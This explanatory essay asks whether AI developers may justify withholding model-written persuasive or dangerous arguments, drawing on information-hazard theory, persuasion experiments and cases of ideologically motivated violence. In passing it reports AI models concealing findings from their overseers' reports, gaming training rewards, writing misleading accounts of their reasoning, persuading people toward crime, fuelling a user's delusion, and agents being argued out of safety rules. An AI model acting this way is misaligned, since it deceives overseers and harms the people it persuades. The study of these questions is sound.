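# Can an AI developer justify withholding a model's persuasive and dangerous arguments from the public?

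## What does it mean to withhold a model's argument?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold a model, or something a model has written, from the public because they expect its release to do harm. Most of the discussion concerns instructions, such as how to culture a pathogen or break into a company's computers. But models also write arguments, which are sets of reasons offered for a conclusion, and people who accept an argument may come to believe something new and act on it. Withholding an argument seems at first harder to defend than withholding instructions, because giving people reasons and letting them judge is ordinarily the most respectful way to change their minds.

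A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large amount of other text. Its developer does not write the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train these models. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds examples from across the internet to a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising others. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer.

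Because the internet contains so many arguments, a model trained on it can make a case for almost any position, including a case that no human author has made. A user may ask for such a case, or the model may produce one while doing another task. For example, a model drafting a policy memo may work through the objections to a rule and make them more convincing than the case for the rule.

A few people now build systems for this purpose. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that investigates sources, develops arguments and examines objections, so far on philosophical questions about AI research. Each argument in its record has stated premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim can have objections of its own. This structure shows how an argument differs from a set of instructions such as a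 recipe, which a reader can follow but which has no conclusion to accept or reject.

### What a developer can keep back

Withholding a model's argument means keeping the argument, or the model that produces it, from the public. A developer can withhold at least five different things, and a reason that justifies withholding one may not justify withholding another.

The narrowest thing a developer can withhold is one finished argument, which some employees have read but the developer does not publish. The public loses a single text. But if the model that wrote it is available to customers, any of them might get something similar by asking, so withholding the text achieves little unless the developer also changes the model or restricts access to it.

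A developer can withhold a model's arguments by training the model to decline certain requests, which the industry calls refusal. Refusal withholds a whole kind of output, and the developer never sees the particular arguments it has prevented. In August 2025 the research group FAR.AI released a test of whether models will try to persuade people on topics ranging from cake versus pie to recruitment for terrorism. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* recalls that leading models refused virtually every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily complied when asked to persuade somebody else to commit it. On the later test, GPT and Claude models did better and Gemini did worse. The test measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether anyone would be persuaded. Still, the earlier results suggest that developers had trained their models to withhold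 instructions more thoroughly than arguments.

A developer may also publish a model's answer but withhold its reasoning trace. Readers then see the conclusion, perhaps with a tidy justification, but cannot check it against the trace.

Withholding a whole model is a much bigger step. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate inside and around both companies about whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and reserve them for internal use. The worries are mostly about control rather than persuasion, such as models that game their training rewards or write misleading accounts of their own reasoning. But a company that keeps a model for itself withholds every argument the model would have written for outsiders, along with its proofs, code and medical advice, while the company's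 own staff still have access to the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is clearly true of persuasive text, since employees can be persuaded like anyone else.

Finally, a developer can withhold the record of an experiment, including the prompts, the transcripts and the number of readers who changed their view. It can publish either the record or the argument without the other. When the testing group Evals described its work on GPT-4 and Claude, it left out transcripts and the details of the systems it had built around the models. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expresses the hope that this omission would be temporary. OpenAI has since moved towards disclosing one kind of record earlier. According to Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, the company's framework of September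 2026 is meant to get reports of model misbehaviour out sooner, even where it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour.

### Silence, concealment, lying and censorship

A developer is withholding a model's argument if it announces that it has a text it will not publish and gives a rough reason. If it hides even the existence of the text, it is concealing the argument. Lying goes further than concealment. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* sets out the philosopher Bok's definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive.

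An experiment with AI models shows the difference between withholding and concealment. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told several models that they were research agents that had made a discovery, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. Each model had to report on its progress and was told that reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it deleted the result and did not report the finding at all. Three other models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted anything, and always disclosed it when they did. Readers of their reports would know that something was missing and could ask about it, while readers of GPT-5.6's reports would not know to ask.

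In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon arranges acts on a scale from candour, through reticence and secrecy, to deception and lying. Reticence is leaving out something that has no bearing on the conversation, like one's salary when chatting to a stranger on a plane. Secrecy is leaving out something one believes does bear on it. Mahon counts concealment as a form of deception. The sense given above is broader, since it includes a company that hides a document's existence by staying silent, without trying to make anyone believe anything false. Thomas Carson, whom Mahon discusses, holds that withholding information may amount to deception where there is a clear expectation or a promise that it will be provided. On this view, a developer that has promised to publish its safety findings may deceive the public by withholding some of them, even if everything it publishes is true.

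Withholding an argument differs from state censorship, in which a censor forbids other people to write, print or read something and penalizes those who disobey. A developer that keeps a text private forbids nobody anything, and a philosopher elsewhere may think of the same argument and publish it. An earlier version of the entry on liberalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the onus of justification on those who would limit freedom, "especially through coercive means", and a developer that withholds a text coerces nobody. The difference narrows if a handful of companies own the only models able to produce such arguments, because readers then have nowhere else to look, even though they face no penalty for looking.

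### Persuasion and manipulation

An argument may be worth withholding even if it isn't manipulative. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind taxonomy, draws on older philosophical work to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, and AI researchers mostly use this distinction. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.

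Those definitions do not cover an argument that is made openly, without tricks or misstated facts, but contains a reasoning mistake nobody has noticed. Its reasons are unsound, but it exploits no one. A slightly broader definition covers this case by treating rational persuasion as changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is changing someone's mind or conduct by bypassing the person's judgement, for example through deception or pressure. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar distinction between reasons a person can consciously evaluate and influence that is often covert.

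Real texts mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body, and they concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour in the nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

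Rational persuasion can also do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation harms people as a process, whatever its outcome. Rational persuasion does not, but its outcome may still be bad. In one of their examples, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person ends up with an eating disorder. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly leave the circumstances in which rational persuasion causes harm outside the scope of their paper. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which Kong (2025) quotes in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, prohibits subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An argument laid out for inspection uses none of these techniques. A developer worried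 about an argument that looks good therefore has very little research or law to draw on, compared with one worried about manipulation.

### Persuasive, sound, dangerous

An argument's persuasiveness, soundness and danger are easy to confuse, but none of them determines the others. An argument is persuasive if it changes the minds of people who read or hear it, sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion, and dangerous if spreading it would lead to serious harm.

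| Persuasive? | Sound? | Dangerous? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A clear case for wearing a seat belt |
| Yes | No | No | The tempting but faulty argument that switching doors cannot help in a game-show puzzle |
| Yes | No | Yes | A fluent, fallacious case that a childhood vaccine does more harm than good |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A correct case that a country's threat to retaliate is a bluff, which encourages an attack |
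| To very few | Yes | Yes | The same case in forty pages of symbols, which convinces almost nobody except one general |

The argument about the bluff is awkward because nobody who wanted it suppressed could claim to be protecting people from error. It fits Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information, well enough. The example of the general shows that an argument that fails to persuade most people can still be dangerous, since it may reach the wrong reader.

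### An invented case

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model. During a longer task, the model writes a 3,000-word argument against a widely accepted moral limit on what people may do to one another even for good ends. Two hundred employees read the argument, and 60 say it convinced them. The developer then gives it to ten specialists. None finds a flaw, though two suspect there is one.

The case and its numbers are fictional. The restraint is deliberately unnamed, because readers who had a particular one in mind would tend to judge that restraint and forget about the withholding. The figures are also less informative than they look, because employees of an AI company are not a representative sample of the public, and people who say they are convinced that day may not act on it a year later.

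The case comes in three versions:

- The argument is sound. The restraint really is mistaken, and by withholding the text the developer leaves people in error. Release might still do harm, if some readers drop the restraint in situations the argument never covered.
- The argument is unsound. There is a flaw that the ten specialists missed, and 60 people now believe something false for bad reasons. Release would spread the mistake, and would also put the text in front of many more people who might find it.
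- Nobody can tell. The specialists have done what they can and the matter stays open.

All three versions contain the same evidence: 60 out of 200, ten specialists, two suspicions. A developer in the sound version has no evidence that it isn't in the unsound one, so nobody can follow a rule of the form "publish if sound, withhold if not" as it stands.

### Who has to make the case?

What reasons would make it permissible for the developer to withhold the text, and who bears the burden of proof? "Permissible" means that the developer does no wrong by withholding the text, not that it has to withhold it. Reasons good enough to justify withholding may not justify concealment. The burden of proof matters most when nobody can tell whether the argument is sound, because both sides may run out of things to say, and then the side with the burden loses.

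One tradition would put the burden of proof on those who object to withholding. The encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* defines a presumption as something that holds without argument until a challenger rebuts it. Under the presumption of liberty, people may do anything feasible unless someone shows sufficient cause against it. John Stuart Mill likewise put the burden on those who favour restrictions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People do not normally have to explain why they have not published something. Readers can also appeal to liberty, since they want to be free to inquire, but that freedom does not obviously entitle them to somebody else's papers.

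Bok reaches a similar starting point from the ethics of secrecy, writing that "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not". Mahon disagrees, defining a secret as something relevant that one denies other people but would want them to share if the positions were reversed. Keeping one fails to treat them as equals, so every secret needs a justification, although a weaker one than a lie needs, and many secrets (surprise parties, secret ballots) are easily justified. How far this applies to the invented case depends on what the developer and the public are discussing. Silence about the 3,000 words looks like reticence if no one has raised the subject, but if a customer asks the company's chatbot for the best case against that restraint, the text is clearly relevant.

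Even Bok supports the developer less than the quotation suggests. In a passage included in *Bok*, Lee's set of extracts from Bok's work, she presumes in favour of individuals' control over secrecy, but only partial control over personal matters. A company's file on how to talk people out of a moral restraint is not a personal matter, so this presumption does not cover it.

Only the developer has the text, the staff's reactions and the specialists' notes, so outsiders cannot examine the alleged danger or rebut it. When OpenAI held back most of GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, the digital-rights group EFF left open whether the decision was correct but objected that the company had hinted at dangers without detailed analysis while refusing public or academic access. This lack of access is also a good practical reason to ask the developer to justify its decision first. The justification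 can be lighter than the one a liar would owe, but the developer should give a fuller one when somebody has put the question directly.

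## How can an argument, rather than a recipe, be dangerous?

A developer that calls a text too dangerous to publish should be able to explain how it would hurt people. This is easy for a recipe, because someone can follow the instructions to make a weapon. An argument has no such instructions, so any harm has to come from what people do or suffer after reading it.

### Bostrom's information hazards

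Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), whose catalogue of hazards includes true information that may cause harm itself or help someone else cause it, even if that information has not yet spread.

He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and most recipes are data hazards. An idea hazard is a general idea without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all a capable physicist needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to something people already know. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary who learns which of them worry the experts most has far fewer to consider.

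Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. Adversarial hazards strengthen an enemy or a rival, as when a burglar learns where a family keeps its money. A correct argument that a country's threat to retaliate is a bluff is also an adversarial hazard. Most other kinds of hazard don't require ill will, but neither do some adversarial ones. Bostrom includes the case of a job applicant who gets the job because they know more than you, even though they didn't mean to harm you.

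Of the hazards that don't require an enemy, the ideological hazard fits arguments best, in which information leads someone astray by combining with their false beliefs or gaps in their knowledge. Bostrom imagines Bob, who does whatever a certain scripture commands and then learns that it commands him to drink sea water. What he learns is true, but acting on it harms him. Arguments often work this way, because the author supplies some of the premises and the reader the rest. In a psychological-reaction hazard, the harm is the distress that the information causes. Bostrom's example is a dying mother who hears that her only son has been killed in a war.

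He also describes norm hazards, in which information disrupts the shared expectations that a norm depends on. The invented 3,000-word argument against a moral restraint might cause this kind of harm even among readers it fails to convince. Someone who still accepts the restraint may stop observing it after hearing that 60 of 200 colleagues no longer believe in it.

Bostrom's term "information hazard" covers only true information, so it excludes a false but convincing argument, however much damage the argument does. Bostrom sets false information aside partly because many of its harms are obvious. But a developer has to treat sound and unsound arguments separately, because the remedies differ. A good refutation may remove both the mistake and the danger in an unsound argument. A sound argument can't be refuted, though Bostrom thinks some ideological hazards come from partial information and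 that the best response may be to provide more. When nobody can tell whether an argument is sound, the developer doesn't know which remedy to look for.

Bostrom also does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms in his catalogue are, so a developer can use his terms to describe a danger but not to show that it is likely.

### Means and wishes

An argument can make someone want to cause harm who did not want to before, though that person must still find the means. A recipe gives the means to people who already want to cause harm, as the book *Hit Man* did. In 1993 James Perry murdered a disabled boy, his mother and his nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry, hoping to get a trust fund of nearly $2 million, so the book did not give him his motive. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) recounts that Perry had never killed anyone before and followed at least 20 of the book's instructions.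 A representative of the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting murder, and the case ended in a settlement worth millions.

The motive for an attack and the means to carry it out can come from different sources. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report that Bartkus met his alleged supplier in online forums devoted to anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children. According to the criminal complaint, he also asked an AI chat application about explosives. A model trained to refuse such questions would have withheld some of the means, but it would not have countered the argument against procreation, which he had already accepted.

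An argument can make more people want to do harm, whereas a recipe adds danger only among those who already want to. But an argument has to convince each reader, while a recipe works whether or not its user thinks it wise.

This last difference affects who is responsible. Someone who weighs reasons and acts on them has adopted them, and we normally blame that person first. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle of free expression relies on a similar distinction between giving people reasons and giving them means. But a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes includes the awkward question of whether someone who advises a bank robbery is really less responsible than the getaway driver. We can blame the robber fully and still blame the adviser, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

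The reader's judgement also excuses the developer less in some cases. It excuses little if the reader is a child or is losing touch with reality. It excuses less than usual if the text contains a flaw that ten specialists failed to find, because a reader who examined the text carefully and was fooled has not been careless. And a developer with millions of readers may be fairly sure that a few will act on a text, even though it cannot know which ones.

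### A reader is convinced and acts

An argument leads to harm most directly when someone reads it, accepts its conclusion, treats that conclusion as a reason to act, finds the means and goes through with it. Readers drop out at every step, and those who remain have often added something of their own.

Anti-natalism shows how much readers can add to an argument. *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (The Intercept, 2025) summarizes the case against having children made by the South African philosopher David Benatar, anti-natalism's best-known academic defender. He argues that coming into existence seriously harms a person, while people who never exist are deprived of nothing. Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, distinguishes anti-natalism from pro-mortalism, which holds that it is desirable to cease to exist but opposes harming others,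 and from efilism ("life" spelled backwards), which treats the extermination of all conscious organisms as morally desirable. Bartkus, the Palm Springs bomber, was an efilist. He needed to add only a few premises to Benatar's thesis, which Oxford University Press publishes, to reach that view, and Benatar had no control over who would add them.

An argument can motivate an attack even if it is a good one. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Texas man over an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". These are allegations. Advocacy groups that have given grave warnings about AI condemned the violence, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Many serious people accept some version of the argument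 that AI could destroy humanity, and they may be right.

### A reader is harmed by believing it

An argument can also harm the person who reads it, by causing despair, terror or self-harm, but the evidence for this is mostly poor. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who knew of it and did not help to create it. Stories of people panicking over it were probably exaggerated. McHugh describes a more serious recent case, in which the family of a 29-year-old woman filed a lawsuit in June 2026. They allege that in the weeks before her death ChatGPT fuelled her belief that she was a religious prophet, even after she told it that she had been hospitalised for her mental health. If the allegation is true, the belief did harm her. But a chatbot that responds to one person's delusion over several weeks is very different from a published text, so the case is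 weak evidence of what a text would do.

The ancient example is Hegesias of Cyrene, a Greek philosopher active around 290 BC, who taught that happiness is impossible and was known in antiquity as the "Death-Persuader". In the usual story, he lectured in Alexandria on the miseries of life so persuasively that some of his listeners killed themselves, and King Ptolemy barred him from lecturing on the subject.

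There is very little evidence for this story. *Students' Suicide in Ptolemaic Alexandria?* (Pozdnev, 2017) traces it to one sentence by Cicero, who wrote more than two centuries after Hegesias and introduced the ban with "is said to". Two later writers, Valerius Maximus and Plutarch, sound more certain, but they appear to have taken the story from Cicero. Plutarch adds that the hearers starved themselves, a detail he probably took from the title of a book by Hegesias in which a man fasting to death tells his friends what is wrong with life.

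Pozdnev also argues that Cicero's sentence does not attest any suicides. He reads the Latin as saying that the king banned the lectures because he feared hearers might kill themselves. Most translators take it to mean that people really died, and Pozdnev concedes that parallels for his reading are hard to find. Even on the usual translation, Cicero is only reporting a rumour centuries after the event.

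If Pozdnev is right, Ptolemy, much like a developer with an unpublished text, had a persuasive argument in front of him and could only guess at its effects. He also had the power of a state, but the argument survived, and Cicero could still summarise the book.

### A third party spreads it

Someone can spread an argument without acting on it or even believing it. A propagandist can take a careful argument, cut its qualifications, attach it to a grievance people already have and show it to those most likely to respond.

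GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism and technology, traces the modern argument against technology to Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber. He claimed that the industrial system is beyond human control and that people are badly adapted to living in it. Versions of his argument now appear among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. These movements give different reasons for destroying technology, but they all see it as one enormous machine that people can only dismantle as a whole. Many of the complaints they draw on are legitimate, which helps recruiters lead people from those complaints to the conclusion that technology should be destroyed.

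Bartkus wanted to spread his argument as well as act on it. Pozzoli describes a website with a reading list and answers to likely questions, and a half-hour recording in which Bartkus raised objections to efilism and rejected them. Bartkus said he meant the attack "to get people's attention". He also complained at length that social media platforms censored efilist content, so efforts to restrict an argument can add to its supporters' grievances.

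Someone who spreads a dangerous argument can do harm without building a mass movement. Byman and Margolis (2026), in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, judge that the terrorist threat inside the United States comes primarily from lone actors and loose networks, often with niche or blended ideologies. A model would be useful to a propagandist in this setting because it could write a different version of the same argument for each small audience.

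### Another AI system reads it

Software agents built on language models read web pages, emails and documents while they work. An agent that reads a persuasive argument for ignoring one of its safety rules might then ignore that rule.

Bostrom uses the term "information system hazard" for an input that adversely affects the behaviour of a non-human system. His examples include worms and viruses, which exploit faults in software. He gives no example of a program whose behaviour was changed by an argument, so his paper provides little evidence that arguments pose this hazard.

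Still, the risk with models would differ from the risk with people, because copies of a single model are nearly identical while people vary a great deal. A text that reliably sways one copy would probably sway most of the others that read it in similar circumstances. The developer can also test the text beforehand by giving it to its own model thousands of times and observing what the model does.

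### One reader in 100,000

Suppose an argument moves one reader in 100,000 to violence, and 50 million people read it:

50,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 500 people

Both numbers are invented, but they show that an argument almost everybody rejects can still do a lot of harm if enough people read it. At one reader in ten million, the same calculation gives five people.

The figure of 500 holds only if all 50 million people read the text and late readers turn violent at the same rate as early ones, who may have gone looking for it. If 400 of the 500 would have turned violent anyway, the argument is responsible for only 100. The figure also leaves out readers whom the text dissuades from violence. If it dissuaded one reader in 50,000, publication would leave 500 fewer violent people overall. The figure is also not a count of attacks, because some of the 500 will lack the means or lose their nerve.

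A developer also has almost no way to measure such a rate. Suppose 200 employees read the text and none becomes violent. If the true rate were one in 100,000, this would happen about 99.8% of the time, so it is hardly reassuring. Even if the employees were a random sample of the public, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.5%, which would still allow for some 750,000 violent people among 50 million readers. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000 readers and no incidents, and showing the text to that many people would nearly amount to publishing it. Experiments that measure how far an argument shifts average opinion don't measure this rate either, since the average could hardly move while a handful of readers became dangerous.

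### Do arguments cause violence by themselves?

A sceptic may reply that arguments seldom cause anyone to act, and that people who turn violent usually have other troubles. Most people who share Bartkus's philosophy have never bombed anything, and he did have other troubles. The Intercept reports that he said he had borderline personality disorder and described his position as "I'm angry that I exist". A leading efilist, who posts videos as inmendham, denounced the bombing and described the dangerous people as those who are lonely or despondent and have little invested in their own lives.

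But an argument can help cause violence without being sufficient by itself. A rate of one in 100,000 already assumes that the other 99,999 readers do nothing violent, and an audience of 50 million will include many people who are lonely, angry or ill. The argument may also determine who gets hurt. Bartkus said he regarded IVF as "kind of the epitome of pro-life ideology", and an equally angry person with different beliefs would have had no reason to choose a fertility clinic.

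This reply is weaker if people like Bartkus would have found some other justification, because withholding one argument would then change who the victims were without reducing their number. Case histories cannot show whether they would have, because they cover only people who acted. GNET cites research that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, but a general distrust of institutions could produce both. Better evidence would compare the amount of violence committed by people who had encountered a particular argument with the amount committed by similar people who had not. Without such evidence, a developer can reasonably say that it would be responsible for some of the 500, but not how many.

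## How strongly do AI arguments move people?

Researchers have measured how far AI arguments shift ordinary people's opinions, in experiments with thousands of participants, but nobody has measured how often an argument turns a reader violent. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat by text with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group has a neutral conversation or none. The effect, in percentage points, is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. An effect of 10 points doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them could have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move.

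### What makes a model more persuasive?

The largest of these projects, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was published in *Science*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The most persuasive model without extra training, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points.

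A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. Ten times as much computation in pre-training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. A developer therefore can't infer a model's persuasiveness from its size and would have to test each new version.

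Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by 2.3 points, but increased that of the companies' own models by only 0.6. One small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference.

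Personalisation, which worries many commentators, added very little. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions their age, politics and other details, raised the effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. A propagandist would therefore probably gain little by tailoring arguments on ordinary political issues to small audiences.

The instructions given to the model mattered more. Models moved opinion by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive: appealing to the listener's moral values, and drawing out their views before arguing. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the explainable differences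 in persuasion.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 of those claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. They also compared a sample of the model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

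The evidence suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, which slightly raised its share of inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, the number of false ones made no further difference. Perhaps a model instructed to produce more facts runs short of true ones. If so, a persuasive text could work just as well after a developer replaced every false statement in it with a true one.

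### Debate champions and canvassers

Human persuaders are a useful comparison because society already lets them argue freely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The first three experiments concerned British policy issues. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 past conversations, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

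| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but they still lost. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 individual human estimates was higher than the average for AI.

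The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made them write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while a model without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. With them, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This makes the result less relevant to a finished text than it first appears. A human author can spend a month on 3,000 words, so an AI that wins by producing claims quickly may have little advantage in writing. The experiments also used familiar policy questions. They show that models can use known arguments better than champions can, but they don't test whether a model could find a persuasive argument that no person had thought of, which the developer in the invented case may have.

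In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that conversations with seven models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. They ran two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### How long the effect lasts

Most, but not all, of the effect fades. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in their own experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their opinions a second time. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

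This is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about public opinion, at least if people see the argument only once, but less so for one worried about someone who might act within a week of reading it.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Participants in the studies so far had all agreed, for money, to a conversation meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After a four-week period for getting used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income,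 a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. Support shifted by 1 percentage point in the stealth group, which was within the margin of error, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

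These points measure the share of people voting yes, so the 21 shouldn't be compared directly with the 13 in the table above. On the original five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The two teams, working in different countries, found almost the same effect for a persuasive conversation.

The stealth version failed partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, even though the researchers had chosen basic income for its links with jobs, money and AI. They then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and by the end 60% had encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the argument reached, and those with more openings for it were no more persuaded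 than those with fewer. A passing mention of basic income was about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users of the stealth version also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

This experiment should considerably ease a developer's fear that a released model will slip a dangerous argument into conversations about unrelated things, such as holidays and spreadsheets. It is much weaker evidence about publication, because people choose to open a published argument and may spend an hour on it, and those who pass it on will pick friends they expect to be interested. Readers wouldn't be a random sample of voters, and some would be reading because they already half believed the conclusion. Velez and colleagues also point out that their instruction was deliberately restrained, and that even an effect as small as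 theirs could matter in a close election.

People who expect persuasion seem to resist it better. In two experiments with 3,208 participants, short warnings about AI persuasion reduced its effect by about 48% (Orchinik and Rand, 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*).

### Does truth have an advantage?

One old argument for letting people hear everything is that true conclusions have better evidence and will tend to win. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued either for or against it. A separate check classified 91% of the theories as false. The first three experiments, with 2,724 Americans, used different versions of GPT-4o. The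 table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, true claims were on average no more persuasive than false ones. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than those against them, and came away trusting AI more. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference.

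Truth's apparent advantage in the third row comes partly from the model not following instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory with accurate claims, it didn't, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It persuaded people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. So checking every sentence of an argument won't protect readers from a false conclusion, because a misleading argument can consist almost entirely of true statements.

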